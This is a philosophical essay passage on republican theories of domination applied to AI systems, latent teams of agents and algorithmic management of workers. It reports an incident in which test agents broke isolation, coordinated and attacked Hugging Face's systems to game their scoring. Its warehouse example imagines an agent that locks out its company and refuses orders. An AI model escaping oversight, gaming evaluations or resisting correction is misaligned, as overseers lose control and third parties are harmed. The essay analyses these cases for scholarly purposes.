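These results make it doubtful that current models fully meet the thick standard. They may meet it to some degree, since models sometimes correct a decision for a good reason. On the thin standard, none of this prevents them from dominating people, because an agent that conceals its reasons, or doesn't know them, can still pursue a goal and decide whether to use its power.

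### Requiring machines to be moral

List would allow autonomous AI systems to make high-stakes decisions only if they are fit to be held responsible, or if their legal representatives take on the responsibility. He describes two ways of building a system that can make moral decisions. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which makes its conduct easier to verify in advance, but moral rules are extremely hard to write down completely. They could instead train it on many examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but makes the system harder to check. List also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's inputs and internal states, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators could then reconstruct how the robot reached a decision without relying on its own explanation.

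*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects that this requirement is too demanding. A medical system that cannot make moral judgements might still diagnose patients more accurately than doctors, and more patients would die if it were banned. The reply suggests that regulators could keep checking how well such systems perform and withdraw the dangerous ones, and that no-fault insurance could compensate the people they harm.

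Of these measures, the regulator's power to withdraw a system protects best against domination, provided the people living under the system have some control over the regulator. Even if a moral AI agent listened carefully to the tenant, gave her its real reasons and let her stay, she would still be in her home by its permission. Insurance would pay her something after a wrongful eviction but wouldn't prevent it.

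## When many separate agents dominate together: crowds, latent teams and groups of AI agents

So far, each possible master has been a single agent, whether a person, an organisation or a machine. But separate agents can do things together that none of them could do alone. Five neighbours, for example, may be able to force a family out of its house, and the family may fear them as much as it would fear a landlord. This is a problem for a theory that treats unused power as enough for domination, because almost anyone could combine with almost anyone else.

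### The coalition problem

The political scientist Keith Dowding argues in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (2011) that "there is always a coalition of others who could dominate any agent", so nobody ever has republican freedom. Even kings and generals are exposed because, as Thomas Hobbes observed, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest" if he plots in secret or finds confederates. If domination is a permanent part of living among other people, there is little point in complaining about it or passing laws against it.

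List and Pettit answered that a group dominates someone only if it is a group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a professor and a class. The students could stop the professor from teaching if they all chose to, and they may all wish the professor would leave. But they are only a collection of individuals, each too weak to do it alone, and nothing organises them to act on that wish. It would be different if they had agreed to drive the professor off campus after the next unexpected quiz.

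### Simpson's objection

Republicans can't easily stop there, because they also say that citizens must be able to control their government, if necessary by revolution. Simpson points out that citizens are not a group agent. Apart from the state, they have no way to decide who speaks for them or to reconcile their conflicting opinions. Republicans therefore already accept that people can jointly hold a power without forming a group agent. Simpson calls such people a team.

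He borrows an example from Pettit, in which holidaymakers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a struggling swimmer. Suppose somebody asks, "Can we save him?" before anyone has linked arms. The right answer is yes, although nobody could do it alone. So a team can have a power before it starts to act.

Simpson then imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. All three are kind. Simpson says they still dominate the slave, because he can do as he likes only with their joint permission and would be wise to keep them happy. To identify such powers, Simpson extends Kolodny's test from single agents to groups, and asks whether the members would succeed if they all wanted to interfere together. The three masters pass this test, but so do the passengers on a bus, who could together throw any one passenger into the road.

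Republicans then face a dilemma. If groups like this have power, everyone is dominated by the people around them. If they don't, the citizens have no power over the state, and it dominates them all. Pettit later replied that citizens have plans for resisting governments but none for persecuting a neighbour. This answers the worry about citizens, but it is less convincing for the passengers, who could throw someone off a bus with very little planning.

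### Why wanting to interfere is not enough

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that Simpson's test leaves out the hardest part of acting together. They describe a woman who runs the same route through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could successfully attack her, but one alone could not. Suppose two of them would gladly attack her together. They can't, because neither knows about the other and they have no time or place to meet. Asking around for a partner would be dangerous, since most people in a healthy society would be appalled.

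Two people can attack the runner together only if both want to, both know that they both want to, and both know of a plan. Lovett and Pettit hold that people can have the power to interfere without yet wanting to, provided that the other two conditions would be met as soon as they wanted to. They call such people a capable team. Lovett later used the term "latent team" for people who have already solved the problem of acting together or are just about to. A latent team is like the kindly slaveholder, because only its members' present wishes keep it from interfering.

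Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to explain why even a strong wish may come to nothing. Their model has two people who can stop a third from doing something, but only if both make an effort. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that two diners would each gain 3 if a newcomer left the restaurant, and that standing up to confront him costs each of them 1. The first number in each cell is the first diner's result, and the second number is the second diner's:

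| | Second diner stands up | Second diner stays seated |
|---|---|---|
| **First diner stands up** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **First diner stays seated** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each diner does best by doing what they expect the other to do, whether that is standing up or staying seated. Two outcomes are therefore stable, although the diners' wishes are the same in both. Either both stand up and the newcomer has to go, or both stay seated and the newcomer eats in peace.

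If the first diner thinks that the second will stand up with probability *p*, her expected gain from standing up is 3*p* − 1, so she should stand up only if *p* is greater than one third. If she hated the newcomer more, a smaller chance of support would be enough. But if she were certain that nobody would join her, standing up would not be worthwhile however much she hated the newcomer. Ingham and Lovett therefore say that a group has the ability to interfere only if its members would do so when they all cared enough. A group that fails this test is a "mere multitude" and dominates nobody. Most collections of strangers fail it, especially large ones, because the members don't know one another's wishes and each may hope that others will do the work.

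### The professor and the homeless man

This explains the Encyclopedia's contrast between a professor in a lecture hall and a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. A student who wants to charge the lectern has no reason to think the rest of the class will follow, so the professor can ignore the possibility. In the restaurant, each diner can reasonably expect the other diners and the staff to support anyone who tells the man to leave. They haven't agreed on this and may never have met, but they are a latent team. The man is right to feel vulnerable even if everyone there happens to be kind and nobody says a word.

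Lovett and Pettit give a similar case from the American South in the early twentieth century. A Black customer enters a café where all the other customers are white. The white customers all know that if one of them orders the newcomer out, the others won't object and will help to use force if necessary. According to Lovett and Pettit, the white customers dominate the newcomer even if no one gives the order.

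Expectations like these come from social norms. The students probably think they shouldn't interfere with the professor, while the diners probably think somebody ought to remove the homeless man. A structural theorist could say that the norms themselves dominate him. A republican can reply, as before, that norms only enable the diners to dominate him, but here the norms supply nearly everything that turns the diners from a multitude into a team.

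Dowding objects that once republicans distinguish actual coalitions from merely potential ones, they can no longer define domination by institutions alone. They also have to consider people's dispositions and what people expect of one another. He is right, but this is only a small problem for republicans, because institutions can change what people expect. Ingham and Lovett give the example of laws against price-fixing. All the firms in a competitive market could still raise their prices together, but the law makes it harder for them to arrange it.

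Expectations also matter in Simpson's example of the Dalit who draws water from a shared well in a village where everyone has come to reject caste. Ingham and Lovett point out that his safety depends on what the villagers believe about each other. If they all know that everyone has rejected caste, a villager who privately changes his mind will expect to be alone and do nothing, even if every other villager secretly changes his mind on the same night. But if everyone believes that people in the area generally enforce caste norms, the man is dominated, even if the villagers at the well that day have privately rejected those norms.

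So the man has more protection than the villagers' private convictions. Simpson could answer that the man's freedom still depends indirectly on their virtue, since the main reason the villagers trust each other to reject caste is that they really have rejected it.

### A test for latent teams

These arguments suggest a test for whether separate agents dominate someone. They must be strong enough together to interfere with that person's choices, nobody must control their power on the person's behalf, and they must meet three further criteria:

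- *shared aim*: they want to interfere, or could come to want to and would recognise the same wish in each other;
- *means of coordination*: they have a way of acting together that all of them know, such as a meeting place, a signal, a leader or a custom;
- *expectation of support*: each has good reason to believe that enough of the others will join in once someone starts.

It is harder to say how close a group has to be to meeting the last two criteria. Lovett and Pettit consider three masters who have never discussed attacking their slave but could easily arrange it. They hold that these masters do not yet dominate him. The slave has reason to be afraid, but only because the masters will probably form a team.

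This is difficult to accept if the masters live in the same house and need only exchange a few words over dinner. Even a single master needs a moment to decide what to do. It would be better to treat the criteria as matters of degree. A group would then dominate someone more if its members could start acting together with less time, effort and risk. This fits Pettit's view that domination is greater when a power is less burdensome to use. It also matters a great deal for AI agents, which can exchange thousands of messages in the time people take to arrange a meeting.

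### What counts as one AI agent

Four diners at a table are clearly four agents, because each has a separate body and memory. But an AI model is a file of numbers that a company can run on many computers at once, so "the AI" may refer to the model, one running copy, or a set of copies.

The model by itself is a poor candidate for an agent, because List requires an agent to act on its environment and a stored file does nothing. The file does contain the dispositions that training produced, which all its copies share.

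A running copy of a model is a better candidate for being an agent than the model file. It has a task, tools and a record of what it has read and done. One copy may bargain for a landlord while another bargains for the tenant. Their information differs and their goals conflict, so we can't explain the negotiation without treating them as two agents, even though both run from the same file.

A set of copies of an AI model may be a group agent too. Suppose a landlord runs forty copies of a model, one for each building, and they all follow one policy and use the same tenant files. If one copy records that a tenant broke her lease, another may refuse her a flat in a different building. These copies are like clerks in a company. If they worked for forty different landlords and shared nothing except their training, we would have no reason to treat them as one agent.

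List's standard lets us count agents at more than one level, because the beliefs and goals that explain what happened sometimes include both a clerk's and the company's. We don't always have to settle the number of agents to know whether someone is dominated. If a hundred copies of an AI system can readily combine against a tenant, she is in the same position whether we call them one agent or a hundred. The number matters more for the remedy, since switching off one copy won't help her if the others have her file and the same instructions.

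### Whether copies are readier to act together

We can expect copies of one model to act together more readily than strangers do, for two reasons. First, they may find the same plan obvious. Friends who lose each other in a city may wait at different landmarks, but two copies with the same information will tend to think of the same place. Second, a copy can predict what another will do by considering what it would do itself. If both diners in the table above were copies in exactly the same state, they would make the same choice, so neither could end up standing alone, and both would do better by standing than by sitting. Shared training could therefore give copies the expectation of support that the diners get from social norms.

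But copies are rarely in the same state. They have different instructions and histories, and what they write is usually partly random. They also have to know that they are dealing with copies. Nor can we infer what copies will want from the fact that they are alike. If training has made a model reluctant to harm people, its copies may all refuse as reliably as another model's copies would all join in. Shared training could still remove variety. A human mob usually includes some people who hang back or object, and their reluctance may discourage the rest.

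### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. It later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine what had happened.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how their test would be scored.

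The agents had a *shared aim* because many of them had received impossible tasks by mistake and wanted a way to get a passing score anyway. A method that worked for one would probably work for the others.

The message board gave the agents a *means of coordination*. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours of the first message. Some became organisers. One organiser sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a step or telling others to stop. They were not always well organised and sometimes came into conflict.

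They also had good reason for an *expectation of support*, since they could read one another's messages. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that arrived during the attack also joined very quickly. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the common effort and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

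By these criteria the agents were a team during the attack, and probably a latent one shortly before it, since hundreds of them changed course within hours once an opportunity appeared. Earlier, while they were still isolated, they were only a potential team, like the runner's neighbours. The runner can ignore her neighbours because they can't easily find each other, but these agents overcame that obstacle within hours, even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

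It is less clear that the agents on the board formed a group agent. Lovett and Pettit say that a group agent has an *enduring* will, which lets it decide in an open-ended range of situations. A team such as a consumer boycott has only an *episodic* will, limited to the few matters on which its members happen to agree. The agents divided their labour more elaborately than most boycotters do, but nearly all of their work served one purpose. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the attack's main organisers the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, whereas a company that lost its managers would normally have appointed new ones. The fall was partly due to the attack having produced little that was useful for the test.

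### What the incident says about copies

Most of the agents were copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that this was an internal model and that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". The agent that started the board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget.

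Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, though one might expect each member of a group to leave such work to others. The agents that recruited these volunteers often chose ones with little budget left, and reminded some of them that they had probably been disqualified already. In terms of the restaurant example, these volunteers had almost nothing to lose by joining in.

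We can't tell from the incident how much of this cooperation came from shared training, because the agents were also taking the same test and many had the same reason to cheat. People in that position might have cooperated too. A better experiment would give the same test and message board to equally large groups, some made up of copies and others of models from different developers. Shared training wasn't enough by itself, since the agents also needed a channel to find each other. The exact figures may also be inaccurate, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse.

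It is also unclear whether the agents dominated anyone. They interfered with Hugging Face, but Ingham and Lovett remark that republicans don't ordinarily worry about the freedom of corporations. The attack lasted only a few days before the company cut off their access, so they had no lasting authority over it. The agents also seem to have been thinking mainly about the test's scorer, whereas Pettit requires a dominator to be aware of its power over someone's choices. A similar team that managed people's tenancies or benefits would be in a different position, because its members would have records about those people and lasting authority over them.

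### Mixed groups of people and AI systems

The test for latent teams does not require the members to be human, or even to be the same kind of thing. Ingham and Lovett allow members to be group agents themselves, as when several corporations join forces. People, companies and AI agents could therefore form a team, provided that each member is an agent.

An AI system can also turn a multitude into a team without being a member of it. Suppose a dozen residents of a street want to chase away anyone who looks poor, but each assumes the others would disapprove. They install a program that asks what each of them wants, tells them all that they agree, and sends an alert whenever a camera detects a stranger. The program gives them a way to coordinate and leads them to expect one another's support. If it only passes on messages, it is no more a member of the team than a telephone would be, and the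 residents alone dominate the strangers.

Suppose the residents replace the program with an AI agent that decides for itself which strangers to report. If they always come when it calls, its decision alone determines whether a stranger can stay. This resembles a case in Simpson's example of three masters and a slave. When one master is ready to attack and needs only one partner, each of the other two dominates the slave, because either could bring about the attack by agreeing to it. In the same way, the AI agent would dominate the strangers if it understood its power over them, even though it could not use force itself. The residents would also dominate the strangers, because they could ignore the agent's call or go out without one.

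Companies might become a team through the AI systems they use. For example, every large landlord in a city might let a copy of the same model set its rents. A landlord that raised its rents alone would normally lose tenants to the others. But if each copy can predict that the others will also raise rents, no landlord needs to fear being undercut, and they never have to discuss it. A tenant who could once have moved somewhere cheaper would then face something close to a single landlord. A law that forbids only agreements between landlords might not help her. To protect her, the law would have to stop the copies from relying on each other, for instance by requiring competitors to use different systems.

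AI agents could also strengthen a dominator that already depends on many people. Ingham and Lovett note that a slaveholder's power relies on the foreman who carries out his orders and on the courts and officials who uphold his property. A tyrant needs guards who obey, and each guard may obey partly because he expects the others to. If the guards come to expect a mutiny, the tyrant can lose his power overnight. A tyrant who replaced them with AI agents trained to obey him would no longer depend on what his guards expected of one another. His subjects would lose an informal check on his power and would find it harder to resist him, even if they were a latent team.

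## The company behind the system: who dominates when an algorithm decides

A tyrant whose guards are obedient AI agents still dominates his subjects. Many philosophers take a similar view of companies that use software to manage workers or decide who gets a loan. They see the software as an instrument and think that whoever owns, builds or runs it dominates the people subject to its decisions. But some workers describe the software itself as their boss.

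### "The machine fired you"

When Faizal Dualeh lost his job at an Amazon warehouse for working too slowly, his manager told him that "the machine fired you". *Trust the System* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, includes his account and that of Todd, who picks goods at a British supermarket's distribution centre, where people keep telling one another to "just trust the system". In Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), the London food courier Shaf Hussain says that delivery companies control him, but that he likes having no "human boss".

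"Algo-boss" can mean either such software or the company behind it. ZNetwork's *Resisting the Algo Boss* suggests that "algo-bosses" may recognise one trade union to ward off more forceful ones. Software doesn't negotiate with unions, so the word must refer to the companies here.

The manager's remark to Dualeh is a poor excuse for the same reason. A company acts through its procedures, and a dismissal procedure still belongs to the company when it runs on a computer. Suppose a program compares each worker's speed with a target and issues dismissals. Its records are among the company's beliefs and its target is among the company's goals, so the company fires the workers and uses the program to do it.

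### What the algorithm decides in ride-hail and delivery work

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) give a detailed republican account of such work in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*. They discuss Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders, whom the companies treat as independent contractors. They say people suffer *algorithmic domination* if they are under a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines at least some of that power's operations. "Directly" means that the algorithm can send people instructions without a human interpreting them first.

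Managers have traditionally controlled what workers know, what tasks they do, and how the firm assesses, rewards and punishes them. Software now does much of this. One study found that Uber's app told drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they couldn't screen out trips that would leave them somewhere inconvenient. Workers who ask questions often get a standard reply, and may not know whether a person or a program made the decision. The company has data on every trip, while workers compare notes on WhatsApp to guess where and when to log on.

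The software also changes the pay for each job from moment to moment, and workers can't contest the rate. The company can adjust rates until enough people log on for a Friday night, without ordering anyone to work. Muldoon and Raekstad count this as interference, since penalising an option replaces it with a worse one. Their argument is stronger for pay cuts than for bonuses, which workers can turn down without being worse off than before.

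Customers' ratings determine many of the rewards and punishments. Drivers in one study feared for their jobs if their average fell below 4.7 out of 5, and some workers have lost their accounts without warning or a right to appeal. Muldoon and Raekstad conclude that the company subjects drivers to the uncontrolled power of their passengers as well as its own. But each passenger has only a little of this power, and has it only because the company acts on the ratings.

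Software can interfere with workers more than a human manager can. A supervisor can watch only so many people and has to sleep, while an app can adjust every rider's options day and night. Workers may also reach a compromise with a supervisor, but they can't with an app that communicates only one way. Muldoon and Raekstad treat these as separate problems, because workers who are less able to contest decisions are more dominated, while a power that never compromises is harsher to live under.

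### Why owners and managers

Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the dominators are the companies' owners and managers. Human beings design the software and use it for their own purposes, and the firm has the legal power to set terms and dismiss people. They avoid writing that algorithms make "decisions" because the word suggests agency. They would say the same of a system that needed no human intervention, because they think the "morally relevant moment" is when the bosses choose to introduce the system and continue to sustain it.

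Bosses who introduced a system may be responsible for what it does, but they dominate people only if they have power over them now. The political theorist Gwilym Blunt imagines a legislator who sets up an unjust regime, leaves machines that nobody can reprogram to enforce it, and then dies. The legislator chose this regime but no longer has power over anyone. Muldoon and Raekstad take no position on whether people can be dominated without an agent who dominates them. Uber's owners differ from the legislator because they can still change or withdraw the software.

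Muldoon and Raekstad also call the owners and managers a group agent because they share beliefs and joint intentions. By List and Pettit's standard that isn't enough, since strikers can share beliefs and intentions without being a group agent. Elsewhere Muldoon and Raekstad say the power belongs to the corporate entity, which is a better answer because the company keeps its power when its managers change. Individual managers also dominate workers if they can use some of that power as they please.

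The best evidence for the instrument view comes from co-operatives. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, uses its own software to match couriers with orders and calculate routes. The couriers own the business and can decide together how long a delivery should take. If dispatch software dominates workers at one firm but not at another, the difference must lie in who controls it. The comparison isn't exact, because a co-operative doesn't need fluctuating pay or penalties and so can use software that imposes neither. Muldoon and Raekstad also accept that a co-operative's managers might come to dominate members who don't use their democratic rights. But CoopCycle does suggest that a program can assign work without dominating the workers.

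### Developers, hospitals and patients

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) extends the argument to AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. People rely on these sectors to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who doesn't get the healthcare they need, for example, may be unable to find a job. The AI systems are often too opaque for anyone to work out who caused a harmful decision, but Maas doesn't think explanations would be enough. A dictator could explain when and why he will interfere with his subjects, and they would still have no control over him. She wants citizens to have "participation teeth", legal powers to make developers and deployers take account of what citizens say.

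Maas writes that the AI systems themselves "have arbitrary power over citizens' basic liberties". But she also defines domination as a relation between two agents, and says that decision-making power rests mainly with the developers and deployers. These statements are consistent if the first is shorthand for the power people have through the systems. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) is similarly ambiguous, attributing power over social media users both to algorithms and to the corporations that develop them.

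In her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) argues that the "shapers" of an AI system, who develop and deploy it, dominate the "affected", who include its users and the wider society. She gives three reasons: the shapers make the important decisions, they are hard to hold to account because the technology is opaque, and social structures strengthen them while weakening everyone else.

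Several organisations may shape a system, each with different powers. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks patients for surgery. The developer has set how much weight the program gives to age, while the hospital decides whether doctors may depart from the ranking. If the developer can change the program remotely whenever it likes, both organisations have power over the patients. If the developer can no longer change the program after selling it, only the hospital does. The developer may still be to blame for giving age too much weight, but the patients no longer depend on its will.

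Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, claims more generally that a person's relation to a company or a bot still reduces to relations with other people, those who steer the company or who design or deploy the bot. He adds that generative AI, including today's language models, may change this. His reduction is more convincing for simple bots than for large companies, whose power outlasts the people who steer them.

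### Automation as a remedy

If software can't dominate anyone, people might be freer if it took over the work of officials who can. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defend this idea with an argument that runs roughly:

1. Only an agent with a will can dominate.
2. Officials who apply the law have discretion, so citizens partly depend on their wills.
3. An automated system has no will.
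4. So using automated systems instead of officials' discretion removes a source of domination.

Sparks and Jayaram's example of discretion is the rule that police may search people on "reasonable suspicion". Pettit accepts official discretion if people can contest the decisions, have good reason to trust the officials, and have equal influence over the law, which must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram think the police would still have some power to search people at will, because the standard is vague and courts often defer to the officers. A camera that fines drivers for running red lights leaves much less room for discretion. It can't let a friend off or punish someone for being rude, and drivers know in advance what will get them a fine.

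The obvious objection is that the software transmits the will of whoever installs it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that officials would at least make general decisions in advance instead of deciding each case as it came up. They also argue that the software need not transmit anyone's private will if the people's representatives adopt it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it uses only factors that everyone accepts. A bank's loan program that meets none of these conditions, they say, merely encodes the bankers' interests.

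How good these replies are depends on who can rewrite the rules. Suppose a benefits office replaces two hundred caseworkers with a program that only the director can change. Claimants no longer depend on a caseworker's mood. But if the director can change the program overnight without telling anyone, they all depend on the director instead. The director could play favourites as easily as someone who decides each case, by adding a rule that excludes one particular person and deleting it the next morning. The director also needs less cooperation than before, because some caseworkers might have refused to apply a cruel rule or told a newspaper about it.

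Automation therefore reduces domination only if it removes more discretion than it gives to whoever controls the software. Claimants would probably gain if the director had to publish every change and get the legislature's approval, and if a tribunal could reverse the program's decisions. The tribunal's members would have discretion of their own, which Sparks and Jayaram see as a possible reason to automate appeals too. But claimants would then depend on whoever could edit the appeals program, and adding more layers of software wouldn't remove the need to control the people who can change it.

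Sparks and Jayaram also admit that automation has a drawback. Citizens can blame or resent an official, who may feel it and act differently, but they can only criticise a program. Sparks and Jayaram think this exposure to blame may help make officials and citizens equals. They limit their argument to present technology, and note that a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will would be different.

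### Rule by algorithms

If the trouble is that somebody can rewrite the software, one answer is to let it run without human supervision. In *Why not Rule by Algorithms?*, an essay in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), edited by Balogh, Szalai and Zvolenszky, Zsolt Kapelner imagines an extreme version in which a cluster of programs makes all political decisions, and makes them better than humans do. The programs don't form a single mind and have no desires, and their makers can't control or precisely predict what they decide. Without this last condition, he says, the arrangement would just be "Rule by Software Engineers".

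Kapelner agrees that under this arrangement nobody would be subject to another person's will, but argues that people would still be unfree. In his view, domination has two parts: the victim's own will stops having any effect, and someone else's will takes its place. He thinks the first part is enough for a serious loss of freedom.

To show this, he imagines that a scientist implants a chip in his brain. Whenever he is about to make a career decision, the chip turns off his ability to deliberate and picks an option at random. The scientist doesn't know what the chip picks and may never see him again. He no longer runs his own life, even though nobody else is running it. Citizens governed entirely by algorithms would similarly have no say in how they lived together.

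Kapelner is willing to use a different word if "domination" doesn't fit, and on Pettit's definition it doesn't. The scientist interfered with the person in Kapelner's example, but nobody can now choose whether to interfere with that person. The example is still a problem for Sparks and Jayaram because it suggests that people can lose freedom without acquiring a master, in which case removing masters may not be enough to make them free.

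But not every inability makes people unfree. Kapelner doesn't think being unable to breathe in outer space makes him less free. Rule by algorithms is different, he says, because people created it and could change it, though perhaps only with a major effort. This is a problem for his argument, because if citizens really can change how they are governed, they still have some control over it, and if they can't, the algorithms are more like a natural obstacle, even though people made them. His argument works best for cases in between, where replacing the algorithms is possible but so difficult that citizens' wishes have almost no effect on ordinary decisions.

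### Members constitute, makers cause

Sparks, Jayaram and Kapelner all assume the software has no will of its own. Fabio Tollon's essay in the same collection discusses the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that machines only carry out functions while humans set the targets. But an agent can dominate people while pursuing someone else's targets, as a plantation overseer does. A better test is whether the system has beliefs and goals distinct from its makers'.

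The attitudes of a company's members jointly determine the company's own attitudes, whereas an AI system's attitudes are more separate from those of its makers. List therefore describes people's relation to the groups they form as often *constitutive*, and their relation to the AI systems they make as typically only *causal*.

Suppose that the three managers in the earlier example all come to believe that the worker never broke the rule, and vote accordingly. The company's view changes with theirs. But if every engineer who trained an AI agent comes to regret the goal they gave it, the agent still has that goal until somebody retrains it.

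A sceptic about group agents can argue that a company's attitudes are just its members' attitudes, and List and Pettit need their impossibility theorem to answer that. List doesn't think he needs a similar theorem for AI systems, because nothing suggests that the makers' attitudes determine the system's in this way. A sceptic can still deny that AI systems have attitudes at all, but can't argue that a system's attitudes are just its engineers' attitudes.

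However, a merely causal relation can still give people power. A slaveholder has only a causal influence on what his overseer thinks, but he dominates his slaves through the overseer. An AI system is a possible dominator because its attitudes are its own, but that doesn't free the people under the system from its owner.

To decide which people share responsibility for what an AI system does, List asks whether they have played any of three roles:

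- an *enacting* role, as someone who knowingly and willingly operates the system without being coerced;
- an *authorising* role, for instance as its owner, provider or regulator;
- a *design* role, for instance as its creator, manufacturer or software designer.

The roles also help us find dominators if we ask what power each person has now. In a warehouse that dismisses slow workers by algorithm, an engineer who left years ago may be partly responsible for a cruel target, but has no power over today's staff. An owner who can change the target has that power. A shift manager who passes on the program's dismissals also has some, but only if he can quietly hold one back.

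### One warehouse, with less and less human control

List suggests that weaker AI systems may be best regarded as advanced tools, while more autonomous ones are new agents in their own right. Suppose a warehouse company uses a program that offers each shift to whoever has worked the fewest hours that week. The program follows a fixed rule and has no discretion. The company dominates the staff because it can change the rule whenever it likes. If a union agreement prevented the company from changing the rule without the staff's consent, the same program could assign shifts without anyone dominating the staff in that respect.

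The company then replaces the rule with a model that predicts who will work fastest on each shift. Nobody can explain why the model gives one woman only night shifts. The company still dominates her, because it can overrule the model or stop using it. A slaveholder who chose punishments by drawing lots wouldn't know them in advance, but he would still be a master. The model only produces predictions and doesn't change its methods to bring about a result.

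Next, the company brings in an AI agent and tells it to get orders out on time as cheaply as possible. The agent may set shifts, issue warnings and dismiss people. It works out that some of the staff can't afford to leave, and gives them the worst hours. Suppose it understands what its authority lets it do to them and could have assigned the hours differently. It then has the goals, awareness and discretion that a dominator needs, so it dominates the staff.

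The company dominates the staff too, because it can reverse any of the agent's decisions or replace the agent. The staff have two masters, as slaves did under an owner and an overseer. If we followed Lazar's reduction and described this only as a relation between the staff and the people who run the company, we would leave out the agent whose choices determine the staff's hours every day.

Over the years, the company lets go of everyone who knew how to run the warehouse without the agent. It can still shut the agent down, but doing so would close the warehouse for a month. The company's power over shifts is now harder to use, so it dominates the staff less in that respect, while the agent dominates them as much as ever. The company may still have full power over other matters, such as whether to sell the building.

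Finally, the company loses the ability to correct the agent at all. Perhaps the agent has changed the passwords and moved itself to computers the company can't reach, while keeping control of the gates and the payroll. When the company orders it to restore someone's shifts, it refuses. The agent is now the staff's only master in these matters. It may also dominate the managers if it can withhold their pay.

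This conclusion depends on the runaway system being an agent. If it were the original fixed rule, running on machines that nobody could switch off, the staff would be in much the same position as the subjects of Blunt's dead legislator. A structural theorist might still call this domination, but on Pettit's view no agent would be dominating the staff.

At this stage, the bosses no longer sustain the system they chose, so Muldoon and Raekstad's reason for naming them no longer applies. The bosses may still be responsible for authorising the system, and a court could order the company to compensate the staff. But the company couldn't carry out an order to give someone her shifts back.
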